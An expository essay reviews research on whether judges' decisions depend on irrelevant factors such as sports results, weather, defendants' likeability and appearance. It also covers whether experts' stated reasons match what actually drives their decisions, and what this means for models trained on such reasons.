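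The ABA Journal covered an earlier version of the study in *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*. In that version, the average sentence was 513 days, including probation, and an upset loss added about 35 days, or 7%. The increase was 63 days when LSU had been in the national top ten. It was also larger for judges who had studied at LSU, and it fell mainly on Black defendants.

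The result for former students is consistent with disappointment being the cause, and it is hard to explain by a change in the cases. The study's main weakness is the small number of games. A college team plays about a dozen a season, so 17 years provide only around 200 games, and a small share of those are upset losses. All the sentences from one week are also exposed to whatever else happened that week. The study therefore has far less independent evidence than 8,200 unrelated sentences would provide, and the results for smaller groups of judges and defendants rest on even less.

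The evidence that outdoor temperature affects judges is weaker. In 2019 the economists Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported, from 207,000 cases, that US immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days. They estimated that each extra 10°F reduced the grant rate by 1.1 percentage points, about 6.5% of its usual level. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in the data and the code, and correcting them cut the estimate by two-thirds and made it indistinguishable from zero. The original sample covered less than five years. When Spamann extended it to 1990–2019, judges granted asylum slightly more often on hotter days. He also found no effect of weather on federal criminal sentences.

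Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, acknowledged errors but maintained that their main results were qualitatively unchanged. Their new analysis excluded Chinese applicants, arguing that judges had less discretion in those cases. However, asylum grant rates varied as much between judges for Chinese applicants as for others. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the exchange as an outsider and sided with Spamann. He concluded that only publication bias or some other filtering of results could explain the combined evidence. Evans and Siminski (2021) had applied similar models to 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales, Australia, and found that most of the estimated effects were precisely zero.

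In a third line of work, researchers test whether a judge's ruling depends on the one before it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, analysed about 150,000 US asylum decisions. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, and the gap was wider after two grants in a row. The researchers think that judges, like gamblers, underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so they expect a weak claim after two strong ones. The researchers could not fully rule out that a claim just looks weaker when it follows a strong one.

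This finding is more convincing than the others because poor randomization would tend to produce the opposite pattern. If similar cases arrive together, for example from one country or one law firm, a grant should be more likely after another grant. The Israeli parole rulings showed that pattern, since judges who had ruled for many prisoners earlier in the day were more likely to rule for the next one. But Chen, Moskowitz and Shue estimate that the order of cases reversed only about 2% of the asylum decisions.

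### Which judge hears the case

The main doubt about Frank's figures is that his magistrates may have seen different kinds of defendants. Random assignment removes this doubt. If a court assigns cases to its judges at random, each judge gets a similar mix of strong and weak cases, even in ways nobody recorded. Large differences between the judges' results must then come from the judges or from something tied to them, such as their courtroom staff.

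*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) studied decisions in US asylum cases, which courts generally assign to judges without regard to the merits. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Luck can't explain a gap of that size, because if two judges each decided 100 similar cases and had a 40% chance of granting each one, their grant rates would usually differ by less than 15 points.

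Some caution is still needed, because a court that officially assigns cases at random may not do so in practice, given transfers, scheduling or specialised caseloads. Averages can also hide differences, since two judges who both grant 40% of claims might grant them to quite different people.

Random assignment of cases also can't identify which of a judge's traits make the difference, because the traits themselves aren't randomly assigned. In *Refugee Roulette*, female judges granted asylum considerably more often than male judges, and judges who had previously worked for the immigration authorities granted it less often. But judges who differ in sex or career may also differ in politics and in how they read the law. One of those differences may be a sincere view about what counts as persecution, which is a legal reason rather than an extralegal factor.

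Researchers sometimes get fairly consistent results when they compare many judges and adjust for the traits they have recorded. Chatziathanasiou, for example, regards the evidence that ideology influences the US Supreme Court as robust, and contrasts it with the studies of sports and weather. These comparisons still have the weaknesses of any correlation.

*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* suggests one reason why irrelevant factors might affect some judges more than others. Such factors can more easily sway a judge who has only a weak preference about the legally relevant facts of a case. If so, the previous ruling could influence the same judge in a close case but not in a clear one, and an average across all cases would hide this difference.

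### What a photograph predicts

The studies described so far began with a factor the researchers already suspected, such as lunch or football. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used an algorithm to find one. They trained it on arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict from the police photograph alone whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial.

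An algorithm predicted from defendants' photographs how likely judges were to jail them. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions about 20 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The photograph accounted for up to half of the variation in decisions that an algorithm could predict from the photograph and the case records together. Much of the variation remained unpredictable, so the photograph explained less than half of the total.

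To find out what the algorithm had detected, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that differed in their predicted chance of jail and asked people to describe the difference. The descriptions pointed to two features. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed or had heavy or full faces. Race, other demographic traits, and facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness, did not explain the results. Ludwig and Mullainathan also found that people who work in the justice system did not already know about these features.

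But a feature that predicts a decision may not cause it. Someone who looks dishevelled in a police photograph may be homeless, ill or on drugs, and the judge may have heard about that at the hearing. Some of those facts could be legitimate evidence about whether the defendant will return to court. Ludwig and Mullainathan present grooming and full faces as hypotheses. The natural next step is to change the face while keeping the case the same, as experimenters have done with a defendant's likeability.

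If a developer trains a model on these photographs to predict jailing decisions, the model will learn to favour well-groomed defendants if that improves its predictions, whether grooming influenced the judges or merely accompanied something else that did. Withholding the photographs would prevent the model from using faces directly, but it might also remove the only trace of a fact the judges could legitimately consider.

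### Missing facts and flexible analyses

The same difficulty affects almost every study of court records, because the files leave out much of what the judge legally has to consider. Israeli law requires parole judges to weigh any pending charges and expert opinions about a prisoner's behaviour. Meier and colleagues had only rough substitutes for these, and no transcripts of the hearings. They calculate that unrecorded differences between prisoners heard early and late would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole effect of case order. This is reassuring if recorded facts are a good guide to unrecorded ones, but that can't be checked with the data.

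When hearing times are set by chance, they can help researchers separate what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call noise from the effects of case details missing from the records, since nobody thinks a prisoner deserves parole more at ten o'clock than at noon. Researchers can't use a defendant's facial appearance in the same way, because it is tied to the rest of the defendant's life.

Researchers can also reasonably analyse the same records in many ways. They must decide which years to include, which cases to drop, whether a postponement counts as a refusal, what to adjust for and how to define an upset loss. Five choices with two options each allow 32 analyses. If researchers try several and publish the most striking, they can report an effect that isn't there without inventing any data. In the temperature dispute, a longer period was enough to reverse the result. In the parole study, Danziger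 and colleagues note that the drop shrinks from 65 points to about 45 if the analysis covers the first 80% of cases in each session instead of the first 95%.

An effect can also be real but too small to matter much for the choice of target. With millions of cases, researchers can detect a shift of a fraction of a percentage point. The previous ruling probably does influence asylum judges, but a model that left it out and matched them in everything else would still reach the same decision about 98% of the time. A model that left out which judge was deciding would do much worse in Miami. It might give a Colombian applicant a chance somewhere between the two judges' rates of 5% and 88%, which would match neither judge.

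## Experiments in which judges decide and then give reasons

Researchers can rarely use court records to compare a judge's written reasons with a good measure of what influenced the decision. In an experiment, they can make this comparison by randomly varying one or two details of a case and asking each judge to explain the decision in writing. If a detail changes the votes but never comes up in the explanations, the explanations leave out a factor that influenced the decisions.

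### The war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn gave their war crimes appeal to 32 US federal judges at a Harvard seminar. Each judge had up to 55 minutes with a tablet containing the agreed facts, a brief from each side, the trial court's judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier ruling. The case closely followed a real one from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an allied force in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was killing civilians, and the trial court had sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The prosecution conceded that he had to go free if the law required help "specifically directed" at the crimes, so the only question on appeal was whether the law required this.

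The earlier ruling favoured the general in some files and the prosecution in others, and a judge had defensible grounds for not following either. The ruling for the defence mentioned specific direction only while explaining a different kind of liability. The ruling for the prosecution rejected the specific direction requirement at length, but it concerned a commander who had been at the scene and whose own army had committed the crimes.

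The experimenters also varied which general was the defendant. Ante Horvat, a Croat, had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and in his brief he expressed deep regret at the bloodshed. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, had gone on to chair a political party and had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. These differences were irrelevant to the legal question. When Spamann described the experiment to law professors, they predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant would.

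The professors were wrong. The vote list in the *Online Appendix* shows that judges upheld Vuković's conviction in 13 of 15 cases and Horvat's in 7 of 17, a gap of 45 percentage points. The precedent made almost no difference. Judges upheld the conviction slightly more often when the ruling favoured the general (9 of 14 cases) than when it favoured the prosecution (11 of 18).

The written reasons read like ordinary legal argument. Twenty judges discussed the earlier ruling, and only ten followed it. Among the judges whose defendant was Vuković, all five who discussed the ruling for the prosecution followed it, while five of the six who discussed the ruling for the defence argued against following it. They argued, for example, that the defence had taken the passage out of context, or that it was *dictum*, a remark that was not necessary to the earlier decision and so does not bind later courts.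 Judges who wanted to convict Vuković would write this way, following the precedent if it helped the prosecution and rejecting it if it didn't. But the ruling for the prosecution was also more thorough, so judges with no feelings about Vuković might also have followed it more often than the ruling for the defence.

Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' reasons did not mention the defendants' traits. In one near-exception, in the appendix, a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction referred to "whatever remorse he expresses," but only to dismiss it.

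If no judge was harsher on the likeable general, a gap of 45 points, taken at face value, means that the choice of defendant determined the votes of roughly half the judges. The other half would have voted the same way with either man. Their opinions may accurately describe how they decided, but we can't tell from the experiment which judges were in that half.

### How much 32 judges can show

Spamann and Klöhn calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The size of the effect is much less certain. With groups of 15 and 17 judges, a conventional margin of error runs from about 16 to 75 points.

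Some of the votes are also unclear. The appendix marks three votes to reverse as apparent mistakes, because the judges' reasons argue for upholding the conviction. Three other judges gave no reasons, though one of them wrote that there had not been enough time to form a judgment and is still counted as a vote to reverse. If the three apparent mistakes are changed to match the judges' reasons and the three judges without reasons are left out, the count becomes 13 of 14 for Vuković and 9 of 15 for Horvat. The gap is then 33 percentage points, and chance alone would produce one that large about 8% of the time.

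The effect also shrank when more judges took part. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) used the same case with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the US. Judges upheld the unpleasant general's conviction nine percentage points more often than the likeable one's, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 299 include most of the American judges from the original experiment. If the gap among those judges was near the original figure, the gap among the other 270 was probably only five or six points.

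The precedent didn't have much more effect in the larger study, even though Spamann and colleagues made it stronger. Outside the US, some judges received a disguised version of the tribunal's decision in the real case, which had the same facts and supported acquittal. They upheld the conviction only six points less often than judges who had the ruling for the prosecution. Even among judges who discussed the precedent in their reasons, the difference was only eleven points. A number with no legal weight also affected the sentences. Before the judges chose a prison sentence, they read instructions that gave 10, 25 or 40 years as an example, and those who saw a higher example tended to choose a longer sentence.

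Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent had at most a slightly larger effect than these biases. That seems a little too strong, because their margin of error is wide enough that the ruling for the prosecution could have quadrupled the odds of upholding the conviction, compared with the strongest ruling for the defence. That could mean a rise from 75% to 92%. They also accept that precedent settles plenty of real cases. After the US Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage in 2015, every American court followed it, including courts that had earlier ruled the other way. Everyone agreed on what the decision meant, and a lower court that ignored it could expect to be reversed. The experiments suggest that precedent matters much less when it only roughly fits the case, as most of the precedents that judges cite do.

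### Students who behaved as judges say they do

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared how 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite US law schools handled the war crimes appeal. The students' decisions depended on the precedent and not on the defendant, the reverse of the judges' pattern. The two groups also consulted the documents differently and gave different kinds of reasons. When GPT-4o was later given the same case, it behaved like the students.

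The result makes poor legal training an unlikely explanation for the judges' votes, since students with much less of it stuck closer to the law. Students have spent years learning to find a rule in a ruling and apply it, while experience may have taught the judges that a stray remark in an old case rarely binds them. The judges may therefore have ignored the precedent because they correctly judged it to be weak, but it's harder to explain their response to the general's regret that way.

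This result is awkward for a developer who wants a model to reason like an expert. In this case, a model trained to follow the law as judges' opinions describe would have decided like a student rather than a judge.

### Cases in which sympathy and politics did not matter

Other experiments with judges found no sign of the bias they tested for. In one of them, the car accident case from Klerman and Spamann, 61 judges had realistic documents and 50 minutes to decide. The accident had links to more than one state, so the judges had to work out which state's law applied. Some had to use a fixed rule, the law of the place where the accident happened, while others had to use a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

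The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party under either test, but they also did not follow the law very closely. Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. In a summary, they add that judges leaned somewhat towards the injured party, and that those given the looser standard tended to decide as if they had the older fixed rule. So generosity to accident victims and the habit of applying the older rule probably influenced these judges more than either party's likeability did.

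With about 30 judges on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a modest sympathy effect, but it was much less likely to miss one as large as the 45 points in the war crimes appeal. The general in that appeal had also mocked the tribunal and gloated about the dead, so he could inspire more dislike than most parties to a car accident.

In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (2016), Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether political sympathies affect legal judgments. They gave statutory interpretation problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Like the public, the judges disagreed along cultural lines about climate change and legalising marijuana. But on the legal problems, the public's answers followed their cultural values, while the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training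 and experience protect people from this kind of bias, but only when reasoning about law.

The law students in Kahan and colleagues' experiment were almost as biased as the public, which seems to conflict with how law students performed in the war crimes appeal. But Kahan and colleagues measured something different: whether people bend a statute to suit their side in a political dispute. Setting one's politics aside may be a separate skill from ignoring how repellent a defendant is, and judges may get more practice at it.

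Lawyers can also expect biases that judges don't have. In Germany, lawyers and law students predicted that judges would be hard on financial speculators, for instance by cutting their damages for being partly to blame for a loss. When 185 German judges decided the cases, they showed no such tendency. In the most doubtful case, they found a doctor partly to blame somewhat more often than a speculator, although the difference could easily be due to chance. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, gruesome language about an injury also influenced the decisions of judges and attorneys less than those of a comparison group.

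### How judges justify a result that sympathy favours

The largest set of experiments on sympathy points the other way. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, gave more than 1,800 American judges short hypothetical cases, and in every case the judges favoured the sympathetic party. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, describes two of these cases. In one, judges were more likely to cancel a credit card debt if the borrower had spent the money on a sick relative than on a spring break trip. In the other, judges had to decide whether an immigrant who had pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport had forged an identification document. Some read that he had come to earn money for his young daughter's liver transplant, and others that he had come to track down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. His reason for coming affected their answers, although it has no bearing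 on whether a pasted visa is a forgery.

In *Why Choose?*, a reply to *Heart Versus Head*, Maroney accepts the experiments as strong evidence that liking or disliking someone can sway rulings that should rest only on legal grounds. But she thinks the contrast between heart and head is a false choice, because the experiments tested only a general feeling of like or dislike and provide little evidence about judges' emotions more broadly.

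These cases are much less realistic than the war crimes appeal. Spamann and colleagues point out that most experiments with judges give them only a short summary and don't ask them for reasons. So the short cases are good evidence that sympathy can move judges, but they don't show how judges would have explained their decisions.

*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports an experiment in which Chinese judges explained their decisions. According to Katz's account, the judges awarded a tenant more compensation for a late move-in date when the landlord had a poor character. They justified the higher awards by interpreting vague standards, legal concepts and the facts in the tenant's favour. For example, a judge might call a delay serious that they would have called minor if the landlord had been decent.

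Each of those opinions could look sound by itself, since a judge could reasonably call the delay serious or minor. The bias appears only when someone compares opinions about landlords who did the same thing. A model trained on the opinions might learn to call a delay "serious" when the person who caused it is unpleasant.

### Whether writing reasons changes the decision

Having to write reasons can change what a judge decides, although the evidence so far may suggest that judges decide first and look for reasons afterwards, as the realists suspected. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave Chinese judges a case that included information meant to make them dislike the defendant. Some judges had to write their reasons before deciding, and others went straight to the decision. The information had significantly less effect on the judges who wrote first.

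Liu then found that making judges wait and think before deciding had a similar effect, so the benefit may come largely from slowing down rather than from the writing itself. In a third study, allowing judges to leave the reasons to someone else, much as American judges let their law clerks draft opinions, strengthened the bias.

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a similar division of labour at a court in Shenzhen, where judges make an initial decision, a language model writes reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the text. Liu's third study gives some cause for concern about this process, because the judge commits to a result before anyone has tried to justify it. The judge may still notice while revising that the argument doesn't work, and Liu's result may not carry over to drafts written by software. Even so, reasons produced this way are weaker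 evidence of how the judge decided than reasons the judge wrote before deciding.

Having to write reasons may affect how strictly people apply rules, as well as how prejudiced their decisions are. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on hard cases, defined as those where the formal rule conflicts with what seems fair. According to Katz's summary on a Bar-Ilan University page, people who had to justify their decisions in writing stuck more closely to formal legal rules and gave less weight to fairness. Whether this is an improvement depends on the case. If someone appeals a day late because their lawyer was in hospital, strictly applying the deadline would probably be unfair to them.

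These results fit Frank's remark that people give up a conclusion when they can't find acceptable premises for it. But having to give reasons doesn't always prevent bias. The judges in the war crimes appeal knew from the start that they would have to explain their decisions, and who the defendant was still affected their votes.

### An instruction to stick to the text

Katz tried to reduce the influence of sympathy by telling people how to interpret the law. The participants were 339 Israeli legal practitioners, mostly lawyers. Only 18 had been judges. Each read four short disputes about an ambiguous rule, and Katz told them to focus on the rule's plain meaning, on what the legislature would have intended, or on the most desirable policy. One dispute was about whether leaving containers of drinking water in the open counted as littering. The water was for hikers in one version and for drug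 smugglers in the other.

In another dispute, a law gave passengers $400 if their flight began at least eight hours late. The plane left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. In the sympathetic version, the passenger rarely complained, the delay had badly inconvenienced them, and the crew's negligence had caused it. In the other version, the passenger was a habitual complainer who had hardly suffered, and the weather had caused the delay.

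Sympathy clearly affected practitioners' answers in the flight and littering cases but not in the other two. When practitioners in those two cases focused on intention or policy, they sided with the sympathetic person 25 to 28 percentage points more often. When they focused on plain meaning, the difference was about 9 points. In an earlier study with 262 members of the public, the plain-meaning instruction removed the difference entirely. Katz suggests that the instruction helped people keep their attention off irrelevant facts. It did not work by making the answers clearer or more predictable.

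Katz takes seriously another possible explanation, that a legislature might have wanted to compensate travellers who suffered from a crew's negligence but not people who complain about everything. If so, someone told to follow the legislature's intention had a legal reason to treat the two passengers differently, and the plain-meaning instruction would have excluded a relevant consideration as well as a bias. Katz replies that practitioners gave such facts about the passengers as reasons in only 36 of about 1,300 written answers, and that leaving those answers out made little difference to the results.

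### What silence about a factor can mean

That reply assumes that people who don't mention a factor are unaware of using it. Katz draws the same conclusion about the judges in the war crimes appeal. Their silence about the defendant suggests to him that they didn't know the defendant had influenced them. Liu and Li assume nearly the opposite, writing that judges rarely reveal their real reasoning when they have been influenced by factors they *know* they shouldn't consider. Both views predict the same written reasons, so we can't tell from the reasons alone whether a judge was unaware of a factor or hid it.

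The judges in the war crimes experiment had little to gain by hiding anything, which makes deliberate concealment somewhat less likely. Spamann had promised not to record their names, and their decisions would not affect a real defendant or be reviewed by a higher court. But judges who have spent a career leaving their feelings out of opinions would probably leave them out of an anonymous one too, without thinking about it.

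Conventions like this can also hide good legal reasons. Chinese courts bar judges from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) describes an experiment in which precedent influenced Chinese judges' decisions even though they said little about it. The American judges in the war crimes appeal did the opposite, discussing precedent that had no detectable effect on their votes. A model trained only on Chinese judgments would have trouble learning that earlier cases affect decisions.

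Length is another reason for caution. The American judges wrote 94 words on average, compared with 262 for the French. Someone who has to justify a ruling on war crimes in a single paragraph will naturally give the strongest legal argument and leave out other considerations, even ones they would have been happy to discuss.

A judge can also give a true account that leaves out the influence of sympathy. Dislike of Vuković may have made the prosecution's argument look stronger. A judge who then wrote "I find this argument persuasive" was reporting the experience accurately, though the same argument might not have persuaded the judge if Horvat had been the defendant. In that case the stated reason did contribute to the decision, but the judge left out the dislike that had helped make it persuasive.

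Judges may have no reason to be ashamed of an influence that they hide or don't notice. Remorse can count at sentencing, but the American judges could only uphold or reverse the conviction of a man facing 27 years. Some may have thought 27 years too harsh for someone who regretted the war and had worked for reconciliation, and they could act on that view only by voting to reverse. Such a vote would still get the legal question wrong, but many people would share the moral judgment behind it.

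The case of the immigrant with the sick daughter raises the same difficulty. His reason for coming should not affect whether a pasted visa is a forgery, but it might properly affect his punishment. A model that helps with both decisions would therefore get one of them wrong if its developer gave the daughter's illness one fixed weight, whether that weight came from judges' opinions or from their votes.

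## Whether experts know what they rely on

Written reasons can't show whether a judge hid a factor or was unaware of it, because nobody asked the judge about that factor. Psychologists have asked experts more directly, by giving them a long series of cases, working out from their decisions how much each fact counted, and then asking them how much it counted.

### Policy capturing

Psychologists call this method *policy capturing*. The expert judges, say, 100 cases that all list the same few cues, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments:

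J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

J is the expert's judgment, each x is the value of a cue, each b is the weight on that cue, b₀ is a constant, and e is the part of the judgment that the equation doesn't account for. Suppose a loan officer scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the best-fitting equation is J = 50 + 4 × (years in current job) − 10 × (missed payments). One missed payment lowers an applicant's score as much as two and a half years in a job would raise it.

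The researchers also ask the officer how much weight they give each cue, often by having them divide 100 points among the cues. A correlation near 1 between these points and the fitted weights means the officer has described the policy well, while a correlation near 0 means the officer's account is almost no guide to the decisions.

For a long time, studies suggested that experts had poor insight into what they rely on. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, review several of these studies, including a 1972 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues of 13 professional stockbrokers. The weights the brokers said they gave to different cues correlated only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their judgments. The brokers also disagreed so much that each of the eight cues got the top rating from at least one of them.

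Experts in such studies tend to overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones. An expert who lists eight considerations may be using only two or three. A model trained to give real weight to all eight would then rely on more considerations than the expert does.

### The lens model

Policy capturing is half of a larger scheme, the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes the model as symmetrical, with the environment on one side, the person on the other, and the cues between them like a lens. For example, a doctor can't see a disease directly and has to infer it from symptoms. Some symptoms are better signs of the disease than others, and the diagnosis will tend to be right if the doctor weights each symptom roughly according to how well it indicates the disease.

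An equation splits the person's accuracy into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy, r, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth. Rₛ measures how well another weighted sum of the cues can predict the person's judgments, and researchers treat it as a measure of consistency. G, or matching, is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. The term with C covers anything the judgments and the truth share that neither sum captures, such as a cue that nobody recorded.

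*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55, matching was 0.81, and consistency and predictability were both about 0.8. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers and also finds fairly high accuracy on average.

These averages suggest that people usually weight cues roughly as they should and lose much of their accuracy for other reasons. Even with perfect matching, a person with average consistency on an average task would reach an accuracy of only about 0.63 if C is zero. Inconsistency is also one reason a model can outperform the expert it copies. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices but were no more accurate.

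None of these figures measures self-knowledge, since a doctor could match the environment very well and still be unable to state a single weight. But inconsistency limits how much self-knowledge can help. If an expert would decide the same case differently on different days, even a perfect description of the expert's usual policy will fail to predict some decisions.

Judges also often lack the environment's side of the lens, which is an outcome that shows whether they decided correctly. For example, no later event will reveal whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction. Researchers can therefore estimate how much weight a judge gives each factor, but they can't check those weights against a correct set. The judge can't either, so a judge who is mistaken about how they decide may never find out.

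### What magistrates said about bail

The best comparison of court decisions with the decision makers' own accounts comes from England. Magistrates there, most of them lay people, decide whether a defendant awaits the next hearing on unconditional bail, on bail with conditions or in custody. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, observed 342 of these decisions in two courts, one in London and one in a suburb outside it.

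Dhami compared several models of the decisions. One added up all the available cues according to their weights. Another, the *matching heuristic*, asked up to three yes-or-no questions and stopped at the first yes, so a single cue could settle a case. For the suburban court, the questions were:

1. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions?
2. Did the previous court impose conditions or custody?
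3. Did the police impose conditions or custody?

The heuristic predicted conditional bail or custody if any answer was yes, and unconditional bail otherwise. In the London version, the first question was whether the defendant had a previous conviction for a similar offence, and the next questions were about the police and the previous court.

On decisions that Dhami set aside for testing, the heuristic was right about 92% of the time in the suburb and 86% in London, compared with 80% and 73% for the full weighing model. A later article on the research, *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), concludes that the courts were "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and the previous bench.

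Dhami then asked the magistrates which information they considered important, and about half replied. They mostly named factors mentioned in the Bail Act 1976. Nobody in either court named the police decision. Only two magistrates in the suburban court named the prosecution's request, although it was the first question in that court's heuristic.

The magistrates may not have been deferring as blindly as this suggests, since the prosecution and the court could have been responding to the same facts. The 2003 article reports that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case, which counts against that explanation, but the thesis reports a substantial correlation between the police decision and the defendant's record. Magistrates also had no details of previous convictions in about three-quarters of cases, so relying on people who knew more may have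 been sensible. Even so, almost none of the magistrates mentioned deferring.

In a separate study, 81 magistrates each decided a set of invented cases with nine cues and then ranked the cues by importance. For 61 of them, the best version of the heuristic used just one cue, and only 13 of the 61 had ranked that cue first. About seven would have done so if they had ranked the cues at random. Across all nine cues, the average correlation between the magistrates' rankings and those inferred from their decisions was 0.09. The magistrates ranked legal cues such as the offence higher than their decisions implied, and cues such as gender lower. By Dhami's analysis, about one magistrate in six relied on the defendant's gender.

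These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the captured policies were unreliable. Dhami built each one from 27 cases, which is very few for nine cues, and on seven new cases the heuristic predicted only 66% of decisions correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Errors in the captured rankings would also tend to move every cue toward the middle. Gender would then look more important than the magistrates said, and the offence less important, even if they had described their own reasoning perfectly. The study of real hearings is stronger evidence because its heuristic predicted new decisions much better.

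Some magistrates may also have known more than they said. Of the five whose decisions seemed to depend on race, four were harsher on white defendants, and Dhami suspects that magistrates had guessed the purpose of the study. The ranking an expert is willing to give a researcher may differ from what the expert privately believes.

### Two policies that fit the same decisions

Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared the heuristic with the weighing model on 639 case files from two Israeli traffic judges and found no advantage for the heuristic. The psychologist Arndt Bröder had pointed out that Dhami's comparison was unfair, because the number of cues could vary in the heuristic while the weighing model had to use them all. Leiser and Schatzberg let the number vary in both models and also corrected how each one ordered or weighted its cues.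 The two then did about equally well, correctly predicting around 60% of new cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighing model used between six and nine. The data could not have disproved either judge's account if one had claimed to consider everything and the other had claimed to look at one or two facts. The researchers wanted to compare the models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decide.

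One judge's decisions also didn't fit a simple list of weights. Among defendants who came to court, the judge gave a heavier sentence to 45% of Jewish defendants and 46% of Arab defendants. Among those who stayed away, the judge did so for 49% of Jewish defendants and 89% of Arab defendants. If the pattern is real, ethnicity mattered a great deal to this judge in some cases and hardly at all in others, so no single weight could describe its influence. But the 89% figure is based on only about 28 people, whose offences may have differed from other defendants', and the researchers found the pattern after trying several combinations of cues.

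### The dispute about introspection

Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cite factors that did not influence them, miss factors that did, and explain their own behaviour no better than an onlooker could. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right but said they chose it for its quality, and when asked directly, they denied that position had mattered.

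Newell and Shanks think the shoppers may have been right. People usually look at such a row from left to right. A shopper who prefers each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before will end up with the final pair, having thought only about quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say the day of the week unconsciously influenced the choice.

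This is a good defence of the shoppers' self-knowledge, but it doesn't make their explanation a good guide to what drove their choice. Position still affected their choice, because rearranging the stockings would change which pair they took. A model trained on the explanation "this pair was the best quality" would have no way to learn that position mattered.

Newell and Shanks also criticise how researchers usually measure self-knowledge. They argue that, for a fair test, researchers should ask people about the information they actually used, as soon as possible after the decision and with the same cues in view. Most policy-capturing studies instead collect one set of ratings after a long series of judgments.

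People have shown more self-insight when tested in other ways. In a 1989 study and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty showed people several captured policies and asked them to pick out their own. People did this much better than their stated weights would suggest, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight".

Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, also tested whether 32 British family doctors could recognise their own prescribing policies. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as ones that lower blood fats, for 130 invented patients. Ten months later, each doctor was shown 12 bar charts of weights inferred from prescribing decisions and chose the three that seemed closest to their own policy. Their own chart was among the three 48% of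 the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

But recognising a policy is easier than describing one. A doctor who knows only that they worry about cholesterol more than their colleagues could often pick the right chart, yet half the doctors failed. In Reilly and Doherty's studies, captured weights also predicted people's later judgments better than stated weights in almost every case, so people's statements left out something that affected their decisions.

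How researchers ask for those statements matters, though. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which Ikomi and Guion held structured interviews with 19 flight instructors about how they made judgments. For 12 of them, the policy they described predicted their judgments better than their captured policy did. A developer who wants experts' stated reasons would therefore do better with careful interviews than with a form that asks for importance ratings. The developer could also show experts their captured policies and ask whether they recognise them.

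### People choosing homes and films

The strongest recent evidence for accurate introspection comes from Morris and colleagues, whose participants made 100 choices between rental homes or films described by nine attributes. The average correlation between the weights participants said they gave the attributes and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Morris and colleagues had asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

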